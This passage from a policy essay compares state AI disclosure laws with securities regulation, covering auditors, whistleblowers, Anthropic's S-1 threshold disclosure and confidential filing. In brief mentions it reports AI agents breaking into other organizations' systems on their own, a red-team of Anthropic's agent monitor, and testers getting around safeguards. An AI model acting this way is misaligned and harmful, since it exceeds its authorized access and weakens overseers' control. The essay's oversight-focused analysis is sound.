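Finding a missing item takes only the document and a list of what it should contain, and software can do much of the searching. For the 2025 Index, the researchers built an AI agent to search for the disclosures of the six companies that had not written reports. On average, it found more information than the human team on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. People still had to discard irrelevant results, but the agent ran on a 2025 model, and current models should do better. A scorer can also catch figures that contradict each other, as some of the brokers' figures did.

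A false statement is harder to catch than an omission because the scorer needs evidence from outside the disclosure. A check for completeness alone can miss many errors. Shen and colleagues cite random tests from 1994 in which the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency could find those errors because a laboratory can measure vitamins. Training data is much harder to test from outside. A model may never repeat a book it trained on, and it can sometimes reproduce a passage that wasn't in its training data by combining fragments of other texts. Someone with access only to the model therefore can't confirm what a developer says about the training data.

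Selective disclosure is the hardest to detect, since every statement may be true. The Index gives a developer a point for evaluating its model's risks before release and publishing the results with the model, but the scorers can't tell whether the developer also ran tests that it didn't report. Similarly, a checklist could not have revealed the doubts that Anthropic left out of its August 2026 risk report. METR knew about them only because it had read the private version.

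## How far the comparison with securities law carries

Shareholders can't inspect a company's private records, just as the public can't inspect an AI developer's. Shareholders rely instead on auditors and on the threat of lawsuits or prison for managers who falsify the accounts. The state AI laws take the duty to disclose from securities law but include few of the arrangements that make disclosures believable.

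| | US public companies | Frontier developers under state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Common accounting rules | Each developer writes its own framework |
| Outside audit | Every year | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Inspection of auditors | A national board | No body with a comparable record |
| Officers' signatures | Chief executive and finance chief certify each 10-K and 10-Q | SB 53 requires none |
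| Lawsuits by people who were misled | Investors can sue | Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue over a disclosure |
| Whistleblowers | Protection, and a share of large penalties | Protection in some states, but no reward under SB 53 |
| Paid readers | Analysts and professional investors | A few nonprofits and journalists |

### Inspecting the auditors

Auditors have a conflict of interest because the company they check also pays them. Until 2002, US accounting firms dealt with this mainly by reviewing each other's work. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors examine how firms carried out selected audits. They visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

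*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) tested whether investors trusted companies' accounts more after inspections of auditors began. Investors react less to profit figures they doubt, so more credible accounts should move share prices further. Companies came under the new regime at different times, depending on their auditor and when their fiscal year ended, so the researchers could compare those already under it with those that were not. Share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, and trading around 10-K filings increased. These results are evidence about investors' trust, which could have risen even if the audits had stayed the same.

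Lamoreaux (2016) came closer to measuring the audits themselves. Some governments, including China's, refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of managing earnings. Countries that admitted the inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the two studies' findings are consistent.

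The best experiment on auditors' independence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For some plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some measurements. Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Those under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

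Illinois's AI audit looks more like the old system. The law requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*), so the developer picks the auditor. METR avoids part of this problem because donations fund it, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), but it still needs developers to give it access.

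AI auditors also lack a fixed standard to audit against. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, includes the company's own rules for selecting outside reviewers and deciding what access they get. A public company also chooses its auditor, but it can't rewrite accounting rules or auditing standards.

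### Signatures, lawsuits and penalties

Since 2002, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer have had to certify its periodic reports. An officer who willfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. It is less clear whether the signature itself adds much. When the SEC first ordered officers of large companies to swear to their accounts in 2002, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that share prices barely reacted. Hirtle found that prices did rise at bank holding companies, perhaps because outsiders find banks' accounts especially hard to judge. If so, a signature might add more to an AI safety report, which is also hard for outsiders to judge, than to a typical annual report.

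Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymized reports of catastrophic risk (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). Officers or directors who have received such a summary can't easily claim later that they weren't told about the risks it describes.

Lawsuits put far more money at stake. Under the Securities Act, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact it had to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sells 500 million shares and each loses $10 when the truth comes out, its liability could reach $5 billion, or 5,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation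 and $3 million for later ones.

Securities law doesn't penalize every omission, though. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors suing over an omission under a central part of the SEC's main antifraud rule must show that it made something the company did say misleading. A company that says little about a subject, or publishes a vague safety framework, therefore gives these plaintiffs little that they could show was misleading.

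### Whistleblowers and paid readers

Employees often know about a fraud before any auditor does. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, employees exposed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health-care companies often bill the government, and a federal law gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from fraudulent bills. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but a gap this large suggests that the prospect of a reward led more employees to come forward.

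Congress added a similar reward for securities fraud in 2010. The SEC now pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, but it offers no reward. Copying the SEC's percentages would achieve little, because 30 percent of a $1 million penalty is $300,000. A senior AI researcher could lose more than that by leaving a job, so a reward would work only with much larger penalties or a separate fund.

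Financial analysts are another check that the AI laws can't create by requiring publication. Irani and Oesch (2013) studied companies that lost an analyst when two brokerages merged, usually for reasons unrelated to the company. These companies' financial reporting then got worse. Analysts are paid to read filings closely, whereas a safety expert who finds a gap in a system card usually earns nothing from it. Analysts will now read what a listed AI developer says about its business, but their clients pay them to predict profits.

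### The threshold in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's stock market listing put a frontier developer under the full securities regime. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. Its warnings to investors filled about 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that they included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing still played down the danger because it mentioned existential risk only briefly among much boilerplate.

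The most informative disclosure came in the amendments. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of a paragraph about AI speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the October version, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the November 2 version, it added that it had failed to spot one in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had decided the threshold was met.

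The threshold requires a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would at the baseline rate. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy applies if Anthropic either observes such a doubling or expects one, and Anthropic based its decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for its newest model, dated a day earlier, reported that this model had not met the threshold. That finding is compatible with the decision because it covers only one model, while the decision was about the company's direction.

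Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of a major safety judgment from a document for investors. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to publish that judgment promptly. Crossing a developer's own threshold is not one of the law's four critical safety incidents, and summaries of internal risks go to the state in confidence. Securities law gave the company a strong reason to disclose it. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew this had already happened. Anthropic's first version could also be criticized for presenting a past event as a possibility. Outsiders can't tell whether legal risk, SEC questions or new evidence prompted the changes.

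The disclosure left out much of what a safety expert would want. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted such forecasts from METR's assessment. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if it omits important facts about its basis. Investors who lost money could ask a court to examine Anthropic's redacted forecasts, but people worried only about safety could not.

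Eight days after the second amendment, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78 (Ingram, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, 2026). Many things affect the price of a new share, so this doesn't show how investors reacted to the threshold. But investors had reason to welcome it. Mowshowitz reads using AI to improve AI as Anthropic's core business plan. A faster pace may raise both the company's profits and the public's risk, in which case the share price would rise with the progress that worries safety researchers. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) noted that sceptics could see the warning as marketing for the same reason.

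Shareholders who did want more caution would have trouble insisting on it. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, the company warned in its filing that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors. The same difficulty could also protect the company's safety work from shareholders who want faster growth.

### One story for investors and another for regulators

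A listed developer makes statements about the same systems to investors and to AI regulators, and plaintiffs can compare them. Pao and colleagues, lawyers at Cooley, illustrate the risk with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but its mandatory reports to regulators had to describe what actually happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court let key claims proceed, partly because the two accounts differed.

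The court also treated precise and loose claims differently. It understood Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver was on board. But investors could sue over Cruise's claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a term with a technical definition. A developer that tells investors its model is "below our critical capability threshold" may likewise have made a claim that a court can test against the developer's safety framework.

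This threat could make developers more honest without any new AI law, but it could also make them vaguer. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, nontechnical language in public statements because plaintiffs will find it harder to measure such language against a definition. That is sensible advice for a client, but outside evaluators need the defined terms that a lawyer would remove. AI rules that required specific figures would leave developers less room to be vague.

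Confidential AI filings also help investors less than the Cruise reports did. The full details of the accident became public after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors suing for securities fraud generally can't demand a company's internal documents until a judge finds their complaint strong enough to proceed, so a report that stays secret may never reach them.

### Governing AI through the SEC

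Strauss and colleagues want to build on existing securities disclosure rules. Companies, courts and investors already understand materiality, and a rule based on business effects would also cover a bank whose AI misprices loans, which no threshold based on computing power would cover. Besides the AI-incident item for Form 8-K, they propose a standing section of the 10-K on how a company tests its AI systems, who oversees them, and which outside models and cloud providers it depends on. Machine-readable tags would make these disclosures easier to compare. The SEC could start with guidance, as it did for cybersecurity in 2011, twelve years before it adopted a full rule.

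Jia reports in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?* that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed something similar in December 2025. The committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects. Jia argues that the existing rules are flexible enough to cover these disclosures without a new regime.

Strauss and colleagues recognized that private developers would escape these duties. A company must register with the SEC once it has a certain number of shareholders of record. In 2012, Congress raised that threshold from 500 to either 2,000 shareholders or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. A fund that pools many people's money can count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind such funds and requiring companies to register once they have raised a set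 amount privately, such as $1 billion. Anthropic's listing has since brought one leading developer under these duties, but others could stay private under the current rules.

The deeper problem is that a reasonable investor cares about their own losses. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. The world's expected loss is $10 billion a year. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $500 million a year, or 0.1 percent of its value. The developer could plausibly argue that this is immaterial. Investors with shares in many companies would bear more of the damage, but would still have little reason to mark down this developer's shares by the full amount.

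Congress can get around this by listing the facts that companies must report instead of relying on materiality. It did so for mine safety, and injuries fell even though most miners were presumably not shareholders. An SEC rule for AI could protect outsiders too, but lawmakers would have to name the safety facts they wanted and would face the problem of measuring them.

### Measuring safety

Accountants can add a lawsuit, a factory and an unpaid bill because each has a dollar value, but nobody knows how to add a model's skill at hacking to its tendency to deceive users. If a company with $100 million in profit overstates it by $10 million, any reader can see that the error is 10 percent. A test score that is 10 percent too low may make no difference, or it may hide that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

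In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues use this lack of consensus to argue more broadly for caution. They examine whether the technology exists to comply with disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing requirements, and whether any agency could enforce them. For example, a law could require AI systems to explain their predictions, but existing methods struggle to explain the most advanced systems, experts disagree about which method to use, and some methods make the system less accurate. A company could then comply on paper while revealing little.

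They also warn that regulators may aim at the wrong target. In 2010 synthetic biology caused similar alarm about homemade bioweapons, but the alarm faded when the predicted disasters did not happen. Controls on laboratories and their suppliers might reduce the danger of bioweapons more than rules about language models would. Heavy rules could also favour the largest developers, which can best afford to comply.

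Some of Guha and colleagues' argument is out of date. They wrote shortly after ChatGPT's first year, when it was reasonable to doubt that language models added much to what a library offered. AI agents have since broken into other organizations' systems on their own. New York has also created an office for AI, though its existence alone doesn't answer the objection about expertise. The point about measurement remains strong, as the wide range around METR's estimate for Anthropic shows.

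Guha and colleagues still support some forms of disclosure. They favour reports of harmful events and better oversight of outside auditors, both of which depend less on a single measure of safety. For example, a regulator can record that an agent broke into a company's servers without having to determine how dangerous the model is.

### Assessors inside the company

An annual report suits a business that changes slowly. If a developer replaces its main model every three months, an audit that arrives a year later may describe a model that nobody uses. Auditors can reduce this problem by checking procedures, which usually outlast any one model. However, a procedure that was adequate for containing last year's AI agents may not work on newer ones.

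Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose to put independent evaluators inside the developer, with access like that of employees doing similar work. The evaluators would monitor the developer continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details under narrow rules, but could not redact a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would report serious unresolved problems to the board and, as the system matured, to a government body.

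Two short trials suggest this can work. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessors.

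Charnock and colleagues point to on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But US inspectors in those industries work for the government, and the company can't send them away. An assessor invited by a developer is in a weaker position. The Gujarat experiment suggests that someone other than the developer should choose and pay the assessors, and check some of their work.

### Public and confidential filing

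Some safety information is dangerous to publish. A description of a safeguard can help attackers, and it could also end up in a future model's training data and teach that model to get around the safeguard. Financial reports occasionally reveal something a competitor can use, but they seldom contain information that would help someone cause a disaster.

The best argument for confidential filing is that a regulator can ask for test transcripts, security plans and failed safeguards that no developer should post online, and a developer may be more candid when its answers won't be published. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internally used models, cite British and American government testers who received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. The testers found ways around the safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

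However, confidential information does no good if the official who receives it misses its importance. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business but failed to uncover the largest Ponzi scheme in history. Other investors never saw those complaints, so they could not judge them. California's emergency office will depend even more on its own staff, since it knows far less about AI than the SEC knew about finance.

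Securities law offers a compromise for information that becomes less sensitive over time. The SEC reviewed Anthropic's draft S-1 in private, but a company that uses this process must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. An AI regulator could receive a risk assessment immediately and require the developer to publish most of it after a fixed delay. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay for information about which models are related. A delay would work better for benchmark scores and forecasts, which competitors can use for only a few months, than for instructions for defeating a safeguard that is still in use.

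### What the First Amendment allows

The US Constitution limits what a government can make a company say. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can usually require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product or service if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more sceptical of laws that make a company express an opinion.

A federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of the SEC's conflict-minerals rule for this reason in 2014 and again in 2015. That part required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court held that *Zauderer* covered advertising and similar sales information, not reports to investors, and that the label conveyed moral responsibility for a war. It left in place the duties to investigate the minerals' origin and file a report.

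Two decisions from 2024 matter more for California, because its federal courts must follow them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against a requirement that companies assess how their online products might expose children to harmful content. The state argued that those assessments were confidential, but the court was not persuaded that this took them outside the First Amendment. Letting developers file disclosures confidentially may therefore protect their secrets but still leave the law open to a First Amendment challenge.

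SB 53's duty to assess catastrophic risk resembles the duty at issue in *NetChoice*, since both require a company to give its judgment about harm. But the court objected that the state was using the assessments to make companies restrict lawful speech. SB 53 concerns different harms, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer, which a state has a stronger interest in preventing.

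According to Pao and colleagues, a federal judge refused on March 4, 2026, to block AB 2013 while xAI's challenge continued. xAI appealed the ruling. The judge had reasoned that consumers could use facts about training data to judge a model's quality. That reasoning may fit SB 53 less well, because few customers would use a report on catastrophic risk to choose a chatbot.

These cases favour rules about facts. A state could more safely require a developer to publish its score on a named test, or to disclose that it ran no test, than require it to label its own model "dangerous". A developer could still object that experts dispute what the test measures, so agreement on test methods would help AI disclosure laws survive in court as well as work in practice.
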